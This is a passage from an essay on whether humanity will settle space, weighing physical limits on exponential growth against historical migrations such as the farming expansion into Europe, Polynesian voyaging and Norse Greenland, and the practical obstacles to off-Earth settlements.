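Murphy gives the local density of stars as one per 100 cubic light-years, so a sphere with a radius of 130 light-years holds about 92,000 of them. Energy use would match the output of 92,000 Suns about 500 years after matching that of our own. Growth at 2.3 per cent a year would therefore have to stop about 1,800 years from now, and sooner in practice, because most stars are dimmer than the Sun.

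Some writers regard growth through these stages as a law of nature. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) argues that thermodynamics, not cultural choice, leads any long-lived technological species to use ever more energy. In its simple exponential model, humans use the whole galaxy's energy by about the year 5600. The model does not account for relativity, as the paper acknowledges. This is a serious omission because even at the speed of light, nobody could get more than about 3,600 light-years from Earth by then.

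### Growth at a fixed speed is at most cubic

Baum and colleagues consider a civilisation that is expanding as fast as it can. They assume that it already gets as much value as possible out of each unit of volume and that its edge moves outwards at some maximum speed. Its size is then proportional to the volume of a sphere, (4/3)πR³, whose radius R grows steadily. The civilisation therefore grows with the cube of time, and any exponential curve with a positive rate eventually overtakes cubic growth.

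The percentage growth rate of such a civilisation is 3/t, where t is the number of years since it began to expand. After 1,000 years it grows by 0.3 per cent a year, and after 10,000 years by 0.03 per cent, about the rate at which world population grew in the first farming millennia. Faster ships would make the civilisation larger at every date but wouldn't raise its percentage growth rate, because speed cancels out of the formula. The galaxy is a thin disc, so growth would slow further once the sphere was as wide as the disc is thick.

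Early settlements might still grow exponentially for a while, because each could found others and use more of its own star's energy, much as farmers got more food from land they already held. But a star's output limits how much energy its settlements can use. Baum and colleagues expect the inner regions of an expanding civilisation to fill up and stop growing, while only the edge advances. Even in the most successful spacefaring future, most people might therefore live in places that had stopped growing long ago.

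### How much the choice of rate matters

All these dates depend on the growth rate. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 proposed ranking civilisations by their energy use, assumed a modest 1 per cent a year and calculated that human energy use would match the Sun's output in about 3,200 years and the galaxy's in 5,800, according to *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026). The paper also argues that six decades of data since 1964 contradict unbounded exponential growth in energy use.

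The 12,000-year record gives much lower rates. The table applies them, along with Murphy's and Kardashev's, to today's 20 terawatts.

| Growth per year | Years to match the sunlight Earth absorbs | Years to match the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (Murphy) | 380 | 1,330 |
| 1% (Kardashev) | 880 | 3,100 |
| 0.08% (energy use since 10,000 BCE) | 10,500 | 37,000 |
| 0.06% (population since 10,000 BCE) | 14,000 | 49,000 |

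If energy use grew at the average rate of population growth over the past 12,000 years, it would take longer to match the sunlight that reaches Earth than the time since people began to farm. The growth argument uses this long record as evidence that growth persists, but its predictions that humans will soon reach Earth's limits rely only on growth rates from the past few centuries. The argument should also use the long record's rate, which would leave room for growth on Earth for many thousands of years.

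### More economies than atoms

Economic output can grow without using more energy, so limits on energy don't settle whether wealth can keep growing. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, adapts a calculation that counts atoms instead. If the economy grew by 2 per cent a year, roughly the recent pace in the richest countries, for 8,200 years, it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Even if the galaxy were made entirely of hydrogen, the lightest atom, it would contain only about 5 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, so each atom would have to support five or six economies the size of today's world economy.

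Karnofsky generously assumes that people could use the entire galaxy, although light would travel only 8,200 light-years in the 8,200 years he considers. The galaxy could not support about 250 doublings of the economy, so an economy that doubled every year could keep growing at that rate for at most 250 years. One that doubled every two weeks, as in Hanson's forecast for the next growth mode, would reach the limit in under ten years.

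He concludes that growth must eventually slow down, or speed up until it hits the limits, or end in a collapse.

### The steady-state alternative

Exponential growth must therefore end whether or not people settle space. It would end within a few centuries at recent rates if people stayed on Earth, or within two thousand years or so if they spread through the galaxy. Because growth ends in both cases, we can't predict whether people will settle space by extending the past trend.

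A steady state, in which people use energy and materials at a roughly constant rate, is an old idea. Murphy points out that Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus, David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill all thought growth was a passing phase. They expected land to set the limit and didn't foresee fossil fuels, so they were wrong about when growth would end. In *The future of growth*, Vinding (2017) considers whether the modern limits could fail in the same way. Earlier forecasters underestimated how well people would find substitutes for scarce resources, while the modern limits depend on the speed of light and the laws of thermodynamics. Vinding grants that physics might be wrong but considers this much less likely, which seems fair.

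A steady state could also be comfortable. The average American used 230,000 kilocalories a day in 2000, or about 11 kilowatts. If 10.3 billion people, the United Nations' projected peak, all used that much, the total would be about 115 terawatts. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives less than a tenth of a degree of warming from the waste heat. To reach the 6-degree threshold, each person would have to use about 90 times as much energy as an American did in 2000, and it is hard to imagine what they would use it for.

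Waste heat is only one constraint. Murphy doubts that people could maintain even present consumption, since they are already damaging ecosystems and using up minerals that nature doesn't replace. He thinks they will more likely overshoot what the planet can sustain and then decline. If that's right, the main danger for the capability version is that people become too poor to reach space.

In *Blue Marble Space in 1000 Years*, the astrobiologist Haqq Misra (2026) lays out several possible futures instead of predicting one. He makes fun of simple extrapolation by applying it to his own research organisation, which would then be worth a trillion dollars within a century. He and his colleagues have drawn up ten scenarios for human technology in 1,000 years. Balbi and Lingam count five with no growth in energy use, and in another, artificial intelligences expand into space at 1 per cent a year.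 The scenarios are only possibilities, so five out of ten doesn't mean a 50 per cent chance, but they show that researchers who think carefully about the next thousand years don't find the idea of growth ending strange.

### Is there room for a space programme under the ceiling?

In a 2014 review for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Nick Beckstead considered the prospects for settling other stars. He took Murphy's figures to mean that people could use 100 times as much energy on Earth without changing its temperature much, and noted that they could in any case launch missions from interplanetary space.

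The hundredfold figure is too generous. A hundredfold increase in energy use would release about 4 watts of heat per square metre, more than the 2.7 watts that greenhouse gases now trap. Doubling carbon dioxide would also trap about 4 watts, and climate scientists expect that to warm the planet by around 3 degrees once clouds, ice and water vapour have responded. A tenfold increase in energy use would be much safer, adding only about 0.4 watts.

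Even so, Beckstead's conclusion holds. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross estimated that accelerating a two-tonne craft to a tenth of the speed of light would take at least 10¹⁸ joules, with as much again to slow it down. People now use that total in about 28 hours. At ten times today's rate of energy use, they would use it in under three. A settlement would need far more than two tonnes, and Stross assumed perfect efficiency, but a civilisation could clearly power far larger missions without overheating its planet. If it collected the energy in space, Earth's heat limit wouldn't apply.

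This reply supports the capability version, because a ceiling on Earth's energy use doesn't prevent people from leaving. It doesn't support the pressure version, because the more room there is to grow below that ceiling, the less reason people have to leave.

### Can wealth keep growing without more energy?

Economists often reply that the economy can grow without using more energy. The energy used per dollar of output falls by about 1 per cent a year. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, calculate that past improvements in productivity could support combined economic and population growth of 1.2 per cent a year. When they model how productivity might develop, waste heat never limits growth under some plausible settings, but does so within a few hundred years under others. Faster population growth can postpone the limit because more people produce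 more ideas, but slower population growth can also postpone it.

The model's answer ranges from a few centuries to never, so it doesn't narrow down the date much, but it does show that Murphy's 400 years isn't a deadline for economic growth. Abbot and Malani think growth might continue for a millennium or so. At 1.2 per cent a year, that would make the economy about 150,000 times larger, so if energy use stayed the same, each unit of energy would have to yield 150,000 times as much value.

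Murphy doubts that such a gap can keep widening. Many devices are already close to their physical limits. Electric motors are 80 to 90 per cent efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the best possible. Once devices reach those limits, all growth would have to come from things that use few resources, such as counselling and fine art. If half the economy depended on physical resources when their supply stopped growing, that share would fall to 5 per cent after 100 years of growth at 2.3 per cent, and to 0.5 per cent after 200 years. Food and energy would become almost free. One rich person could then buy up the entire supply and raise the price, so Murphy thinks growth would stall well before that.

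The history of farming gives some reason to doubt this argument. Farming has shrunk to a few per cent of output in rich countries, although everyone needs food, and no one has cornered the market. But harvests grew over that period, whereas Murphy's argument concerns a fixed supply.

Karnofsky takes up the same objection in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He imagines one person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a year in which every second is worth as much as the world's current annual output. At 2 per cent growth a year, the world economy would pass that total in about 9,150 years. He accepts that this doesn't prove endless growth impossible, but asks why anyone would expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to last another 10,000 years.

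If wealth can grow without more energy, as the economists argue, growth would not force anyone to leave Earth. That would weaken the pressure version of the argument, though a richer world could more easily pay for a settlement if someone wanted one.

### A ceiling as a reason to leave

Some advocates accept that Earth limits growth and think this is why people will leave. In *Growing Into an Interstellar Civilization* (2012), Stephen Ashworth predicts that almost all our descendants will live in space colonies by about 2500, "because we need to grow". He expects the population to grow a millionfold and wealth per person ten-thousandfold, which would make the economy ten billion times larger. He agrees that people will one day have to accept low growth, but he expects this to be a few thousand years away.

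His figures suggest that the steady state would come much sooner. He says that an economy of that size would have only 1 per cent of the power of a fully developed solar system. If his growth rates of 3 per cent a year for population and 2 per cent for wealth per person continued, the economy would grow the remaining hundredfold in about 95 years and reach the limit around 2600. People would have made an enormous effort to delay the steady state by a few centuries.

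Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, has warned that staying on Earth would mean a "stasis world" of "population control combined with energy rationing", according to *Extrapolating to Infinity (and Beyond)*, Making New Worlds' review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*. The review argues that living sustainably is worth choosing, and that people in space would have to do it anyway because they would depend on recycling air and water more than anyone else.

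Falling birth rates have made Bezos's fear of population control look out of date. Rationing energy is a more realistic worry, but only if people want vastly more than Americans use today. If they do, they could move the energy use off Earth and stay here themselves. Bezos now proposes something similar. He told a conference in Paris in June that polluting industries should move to the Moon, according to The News International's *Jeff Bezos says Moon colonies could save Earth* (2026). Robots could run most of those factories, and any workers could live on supplies from Earth and go home after shifts of several months, which would make the site an outpost rather than a settlement. A limit on Earth's heat gives people a reason to send machines into space, but they would found a settlement only if they also wanted to live there.

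## Whether the settlement of Earth resembles the settlement of space

Advocates of space settlement often reply that people have always wanted to live somewhere new. The anthropologist Ben Finney's account of human history in *Exponential Expansion* (1985) supports them. Some of our ancestors left the African forest for the savanna. *Homo erectus* used fire, and probably animal skins, to live in lands otherwise too cold for a nearly hairless tropical ape. *Homo sapiens* walked into the Americas, rafted to Australia and later learned to sail the open ocean. At each step, people used new techniques to live where they could not have survived with their bodies alone.

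Finney and the astronomer Eric Jones called humans "the exploring animal". They end their essay of that name, quoted on the blog Centauri Dreams, by imagining settlers spreading through space and splitting into many new intelligent species.

Finney found individual migrations less encouraging than human migration as a whole. "No specific migration has ever gone unchecked," he wrote. Harsh environments, a lack of new inventions, fading interest or resistance from existing inhabitants had stopped each one. He was ready to bet that humans would try to settle space, but not on how far they would get.

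### How fast farmers spread

The best-measured migration is the spread of farming into Europe. In 1971 the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza compared the dates of 53 early farming sites with their distances from Jericho and found that farming had advanced at about 1 kilometre a year. Their explanation for this speed, known as the wave-of-advance model, uses an equation that the geneticist R. A. Fisher devised in 1937 for the spread of a useful gene.

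Suppose that pioneers multiply at a rate a while land is plentiful, and that a number D measures how far they move. The speed follows in four steps:

1. At the edge of the farmed area, births add aN people a year, where N is the density of farmers. People moving in from more crowded places add D × d²N/dx², where x is the distance from home.
2. Suppose that the density falls off ahead of the edge as e^(−kx), where a larger k means a steeper fall, and that this whole pattern moves outwards at speed s. Step 1 then gives ks = a + Dk², or s = a/k + Dk.
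3. This speed is high if k is very small or very large. It is lowest when k = √(a/D), where s = 2√(aD).
4. Settlers who start from one small area end up spreading at this lowest speed.

So the formula is

s = 2√(aD)

Cavalli-Sforza took the growth rate, a, from people who had settled empty islands, where the population roughly doubled every generation. With a generation of 25 years, a is 0.693/25, or 0.028 a year. He took the distance people moved from African farmers, who moved 20 to 30 kilometres per generation. The diffusion coefficient, D, is the square of that distance divided by four times the length of a generation, which gives 4 to 9 square kilometres a year. The predicted speed, 2√(aD), is therefore 0.7 to 1.0 kilometres a year.

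*Tendencies in the Tempo of Prehistoric Agricultural Expansions*, by the physicist Joaquim Fort (2025), reviews larger sets of dates that put the observed speed at 0.9 to 1.3 kilometres a year. The two ranges only just overlap, but the agreement is impressive because neither input came from European archaeology. Ancient DNA also suggests that farming spread mainly because farmers moved, since only 1 to 3 per cent of early European farmers had children with hunter-gatherers. Most other large farming expansions, in Asia, Africa and South America, also moved at about 1 kilometre a year.

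### What the model takes for granted

In this model, the next valley is always habitable. It has air, rain and soil, and the seeds and animals from the last valley will grow there. A family that moves can expect a harvest within about a year. Its children grow up and move on to land similar enough that they can raise large families too.

None of this is true of Mars. Settlers there would use up supplies until they could make air, food and shelter faster than they consumed them. During that time the growth rate *a* would be negative, and the formula gives no speed for a negative *a*. Later, the population could grow only as fast as people could build sealed living space. Doubling every generation would take about four surviving children per couple, and women worldwide now have about 2.2.

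Farmers slowed down even on Earth when the next valley was less welcoming. On the inland route through Europe, their advance fell from about 1.6 kilometres a year in the Balkans to nothing in northern Germany. Fort and a colleague, Neus Isern, explain this by competition for land with hunter-gatherers, who were more numerous further north. They change the formula to

s = 2√(aD(1 − m))

where m is the density of hunter-gatherers as a share of its highest value along the route. The speed halves when m is 0.75 and reaches zero when m is 1. This version follows the observed slowdown well without any adjustable constant. A harsher northern climate may also have played a part. In the Alps, farming crept forward at only about 0.1 kilometres a year.

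Farmers did eventually move on from northern Germany into Scandinavia, in about 4000 BCE, after a halt of roughly a thousand years.

### The long pause in the Pacific

The Pacific islands resemble space more than Europe does, because they are small habitable places separated by large uninhabitable gaps. Farmers who made a distinctive pottery called Lapita spread about 4,550 kilometres, from islands near New Guinea to Samoa and Tonga, at more than 8 kilometres a year. They first landed in Tonga about 2,850 years ago and reached its central and northern islands within about a century, according to *Early cessation of ceramic production for ancestral Polynesian society in Tonga*.

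The settlers then paused for about 1,700 years, according to Sear, Peaple and colleagues (2026) in *How did a changing climate in the tropical South Pacific contribute to...*, or about 1,500 years, according to Fort. The next islands to the east, the southern Cooks, were 800 to 1,200 kilometres away across open water, against the prevailing wind. Beyond them the islands were smaller and further apart.

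The earliest good evidence of people in the southern Cooks is chemical traces of human or pig dung in lake mud on the island of Atiu, dated to between about 800 and 1000 CE (Sear, Allen and colleagues, 2020, *Human settlement of East Polynesia earlier, incremental, and coincident with prolonged South Pacific drought*). Signs of heavy burning and soil erosion date from about 1100 onwards. People reached the Society Islands, which include Tahiti, between about 1000 and 1080, and the Marquesas between about 1130 and 1210. By about 1250 they had also settled Hawaii, New Zealand and Rapa Nui (Easter Island). This second advance covered some 6,550 kilometres in about four centuries.

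Dates from the DNA of 430 living people are similar. Scimex's *Genetic data maps path of Polynesian migration* gives about 830 CE for Rarotonga, also in the southern Cooks, 1050 for the Society Islands and 1210 for Rapa Nui. These dates replace much older ones. In 1985, Finney thought that people had settled Rapa Nui in about 500 CE.

Sear and colleagues (2026) propose that several causes combined. A long dry period struck the western islands when their populations had grown large enough to be vulnerable. Voyagers may also have acquired better canoes. The islands to the east were becoming wetter, which helped new settlements survive.

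The evidence for a drought is stronger than the evidence that it caused the migration. The 2020 paper estimates from lake mud that Samoa had about 3.7 millimetres of rain a day around 1000 CE, compared with 5.9 in recent decades. The same mud shows a spell almost as dry, at 3.8 millimetres, around 700, but no known settlement followed it. The margins of error are around 2 millimetres, so it's hard to tell which drought was worse. Some researchers think the settlers came through Micronesia, further north and west, in which case conditions in Samoa would matter less.

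The University of Southampton's press article about the research, *The real Moana story* (2026), states as fact that the drought forced people to leave, but the 2026 paper warns that coincidence in time is not causality.

Better canoes are a plausible cause but hard to confirm. The press article says that builders had probably changed from U-shaped to V-shaped hulls and improved the rigging, which would have let them sail into the wind. But archaeologists haven't found a voyaging canoe from the period. The dry conditions may also have come with weaker easterly winds, so that older canoes could have made the crossing.

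If several causes combined, the pressure and capability versions of the growth argument each describe part of what happened. Drought and crowding would have given people a reason to leave, while better canoes or easier winds would have given them the means. According to oral history on Atiu, its first settlers left their homeland because land was scarce. But they were moving to islands with more rain, whereas people leaving even a badly damaged Earth for Mars would be moving somewhere far less habitable.

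Polynesian sailors also had good reason to expect to find another island. Finney argued that after generations of moving east, they would have seen the ocean as full of islands rather than empty. Their experience taught them what to bring, including taro, bananas and pigs. Sear and colleagues cite an estimate that a group needs at least 50 to 500 people to have enough genetic diversity to survive in isolation, so settling an island would have taken several canoes or repeated visits.

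### What happened after people arrived

Not every Polynesian settlement lasted. Finney describes the remains of settlements on rocky islets far north-west of Hawaii's main islands, on atolls near the equator and on Pitcairn. Their inhabitants either died out or left. These islands were small, isolated and poor in resources, as the first settlements in space would be.

Populations grew quickly on good islands. Finney estimates that Hawaii had more than 300,000 people by the mid-1600s. If about 100 founders arrived between 1000 and 1200, the population must have grown by 1.2 to 1.8 per cent a year, much faster than the world's population at the time.

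Hawaiians were expert sailors, but when their islands became crowded, they farmed more intensively and fought more wars. They don't seem to have looked for new islands, and by the time Captain Cook arrived in 1778 they had given up long voyages. This counts against the population-pressure version of the argument, though perhaps they knew that there were no good islands left to find. In the Marquesas, by contrast, people were still sending out canoes to look for land in the early nineteenth century.

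Finney also tells the story of Rapa Nui, whose people cut down their forest and no longer had the timber to build large canoes. A settlement that uses up what it needs to build ships can't found another. In Finney's account the islanders also suffered war and famine, but the famine and a population collapse are now doubtful. In 2024 researchers who had sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders reported no sign of a collapse in the 1600s.

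### Norse Greenland

In about 985 Erik the Red led settlers from Iceland to south-western Greenland. They kept cattle, sheep and goats, hunted seals and caribou, and sold walrus ivory to Europe. They may have numbered 2,500 at their peak. Their northern settlement was empty by the later fourteenth century. The last event in the written record is a wedding in 1408, and their southern settlement was probably empty by about 1450.

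Historians have suggested many causes for the end of the Norse settlements in Greenland, including a colder and drier climate, falling demand for ivory, fewer ships from Norway after the Black Death, and conflict with the Inuit. Several probably contributed. Greenland had little wood and the Norse imported iron, so when trade shrank they lost supplies they couldn't easily replace.

The Greenland colony is encouraging in that a few thousand people lived for four and a half centuries near the limit of where their kind of farming could work. But it also shows that a settlement can look permanent for centuries while still depending on ships from home. A Mars colony might need electronics and medicines from Earth, as the Greenland colony needed imported iron.

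The ancestors of the Inuit moved into the same region during those centuries and stayed. They had kayaks and better ways of hunting seals on the ice than the Norse, so Greenland was habitable for people with the right skills. The Norse seem to have learned little from these neighbours, and settlers on Mars would have no neighbours to learn from.

### Voyages that governments stopped

Between 1405 and the early 1430s, the Ming emperors of China sent Admiral Zheng He on seven expeditions across the Indian Ocean, some as far as East Africa. Finney describes scores of ships, some perhaps 500 feet long, carrying tens of thousands of men. Then the court abandoned the voyages and left the ships to rot. By 1500, building a seagoing junk with more than two masts was a capital offence. Scholars still argue about why, and have suggested reasons including court politics, new inland canals and a more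 inward-looking philosophy. Finney concludes that having the technology to expand isn't enough without the motivation.

He is right about motivation, but Zheng He's fleets collected tribute and traded at ports where people already lived, rather than founding colonies. Chinese merchants kept settling in South-East Asia despite the bans, which the court partly lifted in 1567. A single government could end the expeditions, but it couldn't stop every family that saw a profit in leaving, whereas few families could leave for Mars on their own.

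Crewed flight to the Moon followed a similar course. Twelve astronauts walked there between 1969 and December 1972, and nobody returned in the following fifty years. Many people don't know this. In Do the Math's *Why Not Space?*, the physicist Tom Murphy reports asking 109 college students how far from Earth people had travelled since the students were born. Only 11 per cent correctly chose low Earth orbit, about 600 kilometres up, and more than half thought people had been as far as the Moon.

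The historian J. R. McNeill points out in *Gigantic Follies?* (2008) that famous explorers such as Vasco da Gama mostly visited places where people already lived and could give directions. He argues that the real explorers were the unknown people who first reached Asia, Australia and the Americas. He suspects that they often left because of quarrels, like the losers in disputes over a Polynesian chieftaincy, and only sometimes because of crowding.

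Space exploration also began with a conflict. McNeill argues that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have spent so much on it without the Cold War. When tension eased and both economies faltered in the 1970s, the two countries scaled back their ambitions. But he thinks such reluctance is "always provisional", because sooner or later someone in power will decide that the risk is worth taking.

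The motive McNeill describes counts against the pressure version, because if rivalry sends people into space, the size of the world's population matters little. It also makes the capability version weaker than it seems, since a government that wants prestige can stop once it has won. McNeill thinks it's too soon to judge whether space exploration is a noble calling or a "gigantic folly", a phrase he takes from another historian, Felipe Fernández-Armesto.

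### Antarctica, the sea floor and Everest

People first saw Antarctica in 1820. Two centuries later, about 1,000 people spend the winter there and perhaps 5,000 spend the summer, nearly all at research stations supplied by ships and aircraft. Argentina and Chile have housed families at their bases, and a baby was born at an Argentine base in 1978. No group there supports itself, although Antarctica has breathable air, abundant ice, normal gravity and a coast full of fish and seals.

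Law is part of the reason nobody has settled Antarctica. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 suspended territorial claims, and a 1991 agreement banned mining, so settlers would have little to sell. But nobody founded a lasting community in the 139 years before the treaty either. Whalers ran a shore station on Deception Island, off the Antarctic Peninsula, from 1912 until 1931, and went home when the business failed because they had no other reason to stay.

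People have also tried living under the sea. In 1962, two of the French diver Jacques Cousteau's colleagues spent a week in a steel cylinder 10 metres down, off Marseille. In January 2025, the German engineer Rüdiger Koch came up after 120 days in a capsule 11 metres down, off Panama, which was then a record, and boats had brought his food. People can now stay down much longer than they could in 1962, but they still need help from the surface.

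Murphy uses places like these to test the claim that space comes next. He expects people to live on the ocean floor long before they move into space in large numbers, because living there would be much easier. In a later exchange on Do the Math with an unnamed astrophysicist who favours space settlement, he says he would be more easily convinced by a colony that supported itself for decades on Mount Everest, or even 10 metres under the sea.

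The astrophysicist replies that some of our ancestors must have thought it a fantasy to leave the trees and walk on two legs, and that anything the laws of physics allow will eventually happen. Murphy's answers are better. The story about the trees is one example of something that did happen, and it leaves out all the ideas that came to nothing. There also isn't enough time for everything that physics allows to happen. For example, there are far more possible digital photographs than anyone could ever produce.

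The Everest test is a good objection to the claim that population pressure will drive people to settle space. People looking for room would settle cheaper places first, and Antarctica alone has about 14 million square kilometres.

The Everest comparison is less fair to the capability version. People have a more comfortable valley nearby, so the empty summit mainly shows that they don't want to live there. They put up with extreme places when there is a reward, as in La Rinconada, Peru, the highest permanent town, which is a gold-mining settlement at about 5,100 metres. Someone might want Mars because it is far from any government, or as a refuge if civilisation on Earth collapsed, and Everest offers neither. But a group with those motives would still need to know how to support itself, and a trial on Everest or the sea floor would test that at a small fraction of the cost.

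### Which differences matter

Some common objections to comparing the settlement of Earth and space are weak. The journey to Mars would take about 260 days, similar to the roughly 250 days the First Fleet took to carry convicts from England to Australia in 1787 and 1788. Danger has not stopped migrants, since many Polynesian voyages probably ended in death at sea. The objection that space is unnatural for humans is also weak, because people have lived in Siberia for tens of thousands of years even though a naked person would soon die in winter there.

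The absence of living things is a much more serious difference. Every place that people have settled already had plants making oxygen, water from the sky or the ground, and something to eat. Polynesian settlers lived on fish, birds and wild plants until their first crops were ready. Murphy makes a similar point about the first animals to leave the sea, which found plentiful vegetation on land. Settlers in space would have nothing to live on while they waited for crops, so they would have to bring a working copy of Earth's life-support system. In 1991, eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a large greenhouse complex in Arizona. After 16 months the oxygen had fallen so low that their managers had to pump in more.

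McNeill adds that early migrants had two advantages that space settlers probably won't have. People who left Africa found animals that had not learned to fear hunters, but space has nothing to hunt. They also escaped many of Africa's diseases. Space settlers would take microbes with them, and some, such as salmonella, seem to do better in space than on Earth.

Failure would also happen much faster in space. A family whose crops failed could fish, beg, or walk back to the valley they came from, and a Greenland farmer who ran out of iron had years to adapt. Settlers whose air supply failed would have minutes or days.

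The lack of local people in space matters less, and it has some advantages. Newcomers have often depended on people who already knew the land, as the English colonists at Plymouth did when Tisquantum, a Patuxet man, taught them to grow maize. But Polynesians settled empty islands without such help. Local people could also keep settlers out. Hunter-gatherers probably slowed the farmers' advance through northern Europe, and Finney suspected that any Polynesians who landed in the Americas met people who killed, repelled or absorbed them. Settlers on Mars would face no local resistance and take nobody's land.

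Modern settlers would also know much more about where they were going. Polynesian explorers couldn't inspect an island before they sailed, whereas probes have mapped Mars in detail. But better information helps settlement only if it reveals somewhere people want to live, and the probes have found a frozen desert with almost no air.

### Pauses and limits look the same from inside

The Norse of Greenland also built a camp in Newfoundland, where they were cutting wood in 1021. They soon left, and Europeans didn't return to that coast until the 1490s. This halt, like the one in the western Pacific, was temporary, but some others haven't ended.

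| What stopped | Length of the halt | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers in northern Germany | About 1,000 years | Farming spread into Scandinavia |
| Voyagers in Samoa and Tonga | About 1,700 years | Polynesians settled the eastern Pacific |
| Europeans in Newfoundland | Nearly 500 years | Other Europeans arrived |
| Europeans in Greenland | About 270 years | A Danish-Norwegian mission landed in 1721 |
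| Settlement of Antarctica | 206 years since its discovery | Unknown |
| Settlement of the sea floor | 64 years since the first trials | Unknown |
| Landings on the Moon | 54 years | Unknown |

The halts in the first four rows all ended, but this doesn't show that halts always end, because historians call a halt a pause only once it is over. Permanent halts look like the edge of the inhabited world, and nobody gives them a name or a length, so a list of famous pauses leaves out most of the failures.

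By 800 CE, people had lived in Samoa for nearly seventy generations without settling the islands to the east. Someone there could reasonably have concluded that expansion had reached its limit, but people settled those islands a century or two later. Someone on Rapa Nui in 1300, with thousands of kilometres of sea to the east, would have had much the same reason to reach that conclusion, and their descendants founded no colonies further on. Neither person could have told from the lack of new settlements whether expansion had ended or only paused.

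The number of settlements beyond a barrier stays at zero until people first cross it, so it can't show whether they are making progress or will never cross. In the Pacific, the useful evidence would have been whether canoes were getting better at sailing into the wind. For space, it would be whether isolated outposts are supplying more of their own needs.

Antarctic stations so far produce very little of what they use. In 2018 a sealed greenhouse beside Germany's Neumayer station produced about 270 kilograms of vegetables in a little over nine months. That was a technical success, but the crop was mostly lettuce, cucumbers and tomatoes, which contain few calories, and the lamps and pumps came from Europe. If stations like this one grew most of their food and made their own spare parts within a few decades, the present halt in settlement would look much more like a pause. The last few items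 might still be the hardest to make locally, because a station could make 95 per cent of what it uses by weight and still fail without imported computer chips and medicines, which take very large industries to produce.

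## Who could settle space, at what cost and for what reasons

The capability version of the growth argument requires that one group, at some point, have both the means and a reason to found a settlement off Earth. Rockets have improved a great deal in the past few years, but the equipment that would keep people alive after landing has improved much less.

### Beckstead's obstacles, twelve years on

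Nick Beckstead's 2014 review for the Global Priorities Project lists possible obstacles to settling other stars. He spent 36 hours on it and relied heavily on Wikipedia and interviews with four people. He found several books and papers that treated interstellar settlement as possible, and none that argued the opposite. This is less telling than it seems, because people who think a project is impossible seldom write books about it. Beckstead thought this reluctance explained only part of the pattern, because the sceptical articles he found were so weak.

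Propulsion has changed least since then. Voyager 1, the fastest craft people have sent away from the Sun, would need over 70,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. The engineer Robert Zubrin told Beckstead that known physics allows travel at a few per cent of the speed of light, which would cut the journey to a century or two. Nobody has built an engine that can do this. Chemical rockets can already reach Mars, so propulsion is only a barrier to reaching other stars.

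Settlers could probably protect themselves from radiation by covering their homes with soil. Murphy, in *2025: A Space Absurdity*, puts the yearly dose on the surface of the Moon or Mars at about 300 millisieverts, against about 2 on Earth, and calculates that 25 years of it would double a person's lifetime risk of cancer. Beckstead thought that enough mass overhead would block the radiation. Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) that keeping the dose from cosmic rays on Mars down to 10 millisieverts a year takes about 63,000 tonnes of cover per hectare. That is 6.3 tonnes per square metre, or roughly four metres of loose soil. Settlers could move that much with excavators, if they were willing to live underground.

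Beckstead proposed countering weightlessness by spinning the habitat, so that the floor pushes on people's feet as the ground does on Earth. The acceleration equals the radius times the square of the rotation rate, so a habitat turning twice a minute needs a radius of 224 metres to match Earth's gravity. Nobody has flown such a habitat with people aboard, and Turyshev considers the idea little more than an analysed concept. A spinning station also would not help people on the surface of Mars, where gravity is 38 per cent of Earth's. In mouse experiments, the lowest gravity that preserved certain measures of muscle was 67 per cent of Earth's. Mice may respond differently from people, but this is the closest evidence available.

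Recycling has advanced further. The International Space Station now recovers about 98 per cent of the water it collects, more than the 90 per cent Murphy gives. Even at that rate, a town of 1,000 people would need 29 tonnes of new water a year. The station recovers less than half of its oxygen, according to Murphy. On Mars, a NASA instrument called MOXIE has made oxygen from the thin atmosphere, at a peak of 12 grams an hour. A thousand people use about 35 kilograms of oxygen an hour, roughly 2,900 times as much.

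### Children

Settlers have to raise children, and no mammal has yet gone through a whole life cycle in space. Turyshev describes an experiment in which female mice spent 42 days in orbit, bred five days after returning, and conceived almost as readily as usual. But their daughters had fewer litters and fewer pups over nine months, and the granddaughters also had fewer eggs in reserve. The cause could be weightlessness, radiation, or the stress of launch and landing, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

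It also leaves open whether Martian or lunar gravity is enough for healthy development. Turyshev outlines an experiment with animals at six levels of gravity, from weightlessness to Earth's, and calculates that it would need at least 828 independent animals. That would be a small programme compared with a Moon landing, and it is odd that no space agency has run it.

Evidence on human children would come slowly. In a stable town of 1,000 people who live to 75, about 13 babies are born a year. If 300 births passed without a case of some serious defect, statisticians could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it affects fewer than 1 birth in 100. Those 300 births would take about 23 years, and the first parents would have taken the risk on their children's behalf.

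### How many people it takes

Estimates of the smallest self-sufficient settlement range from about a hundred people to hundreds of thousands. The lowest, cited in *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024), is 110 people, calculated by the engineer Jean-Marc Salotti. Stross told Beckstead that today's industrial civilisation probably needs at least a billion people, and that he could hardly see how fewer than a few hundred thousand could replace it.

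Genetics alone sets a fairly low bar. In a population with N breeding adults, the average level of inbreeding after G generations is

F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2N))^G

where F is the chance that a person's two copies of a gene both descend from the same copy in one founder. Over 40 generations, or about 1,000 years, Turyshev finds that about 390 breeding adults keep F below 5 per cent and about 1,990 keep it below 1 per cent. Neither limit marks a known safety threshold. The formula also assumes that families are of similar size, so a real population would need more people, while frozen eggs and sperm from Earth would let it manage with fewer.

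The amount of work is harder to reduce. Turyshev calculates that staffing one post, such as watching the air supply, day and night takes nearly five full-time workers, allowing for leave and training. If all of Salotti's 110 people were working adults, they could fill 22 such posts, but nobody would be left to farm, teach, mend pumps or deliver babies.

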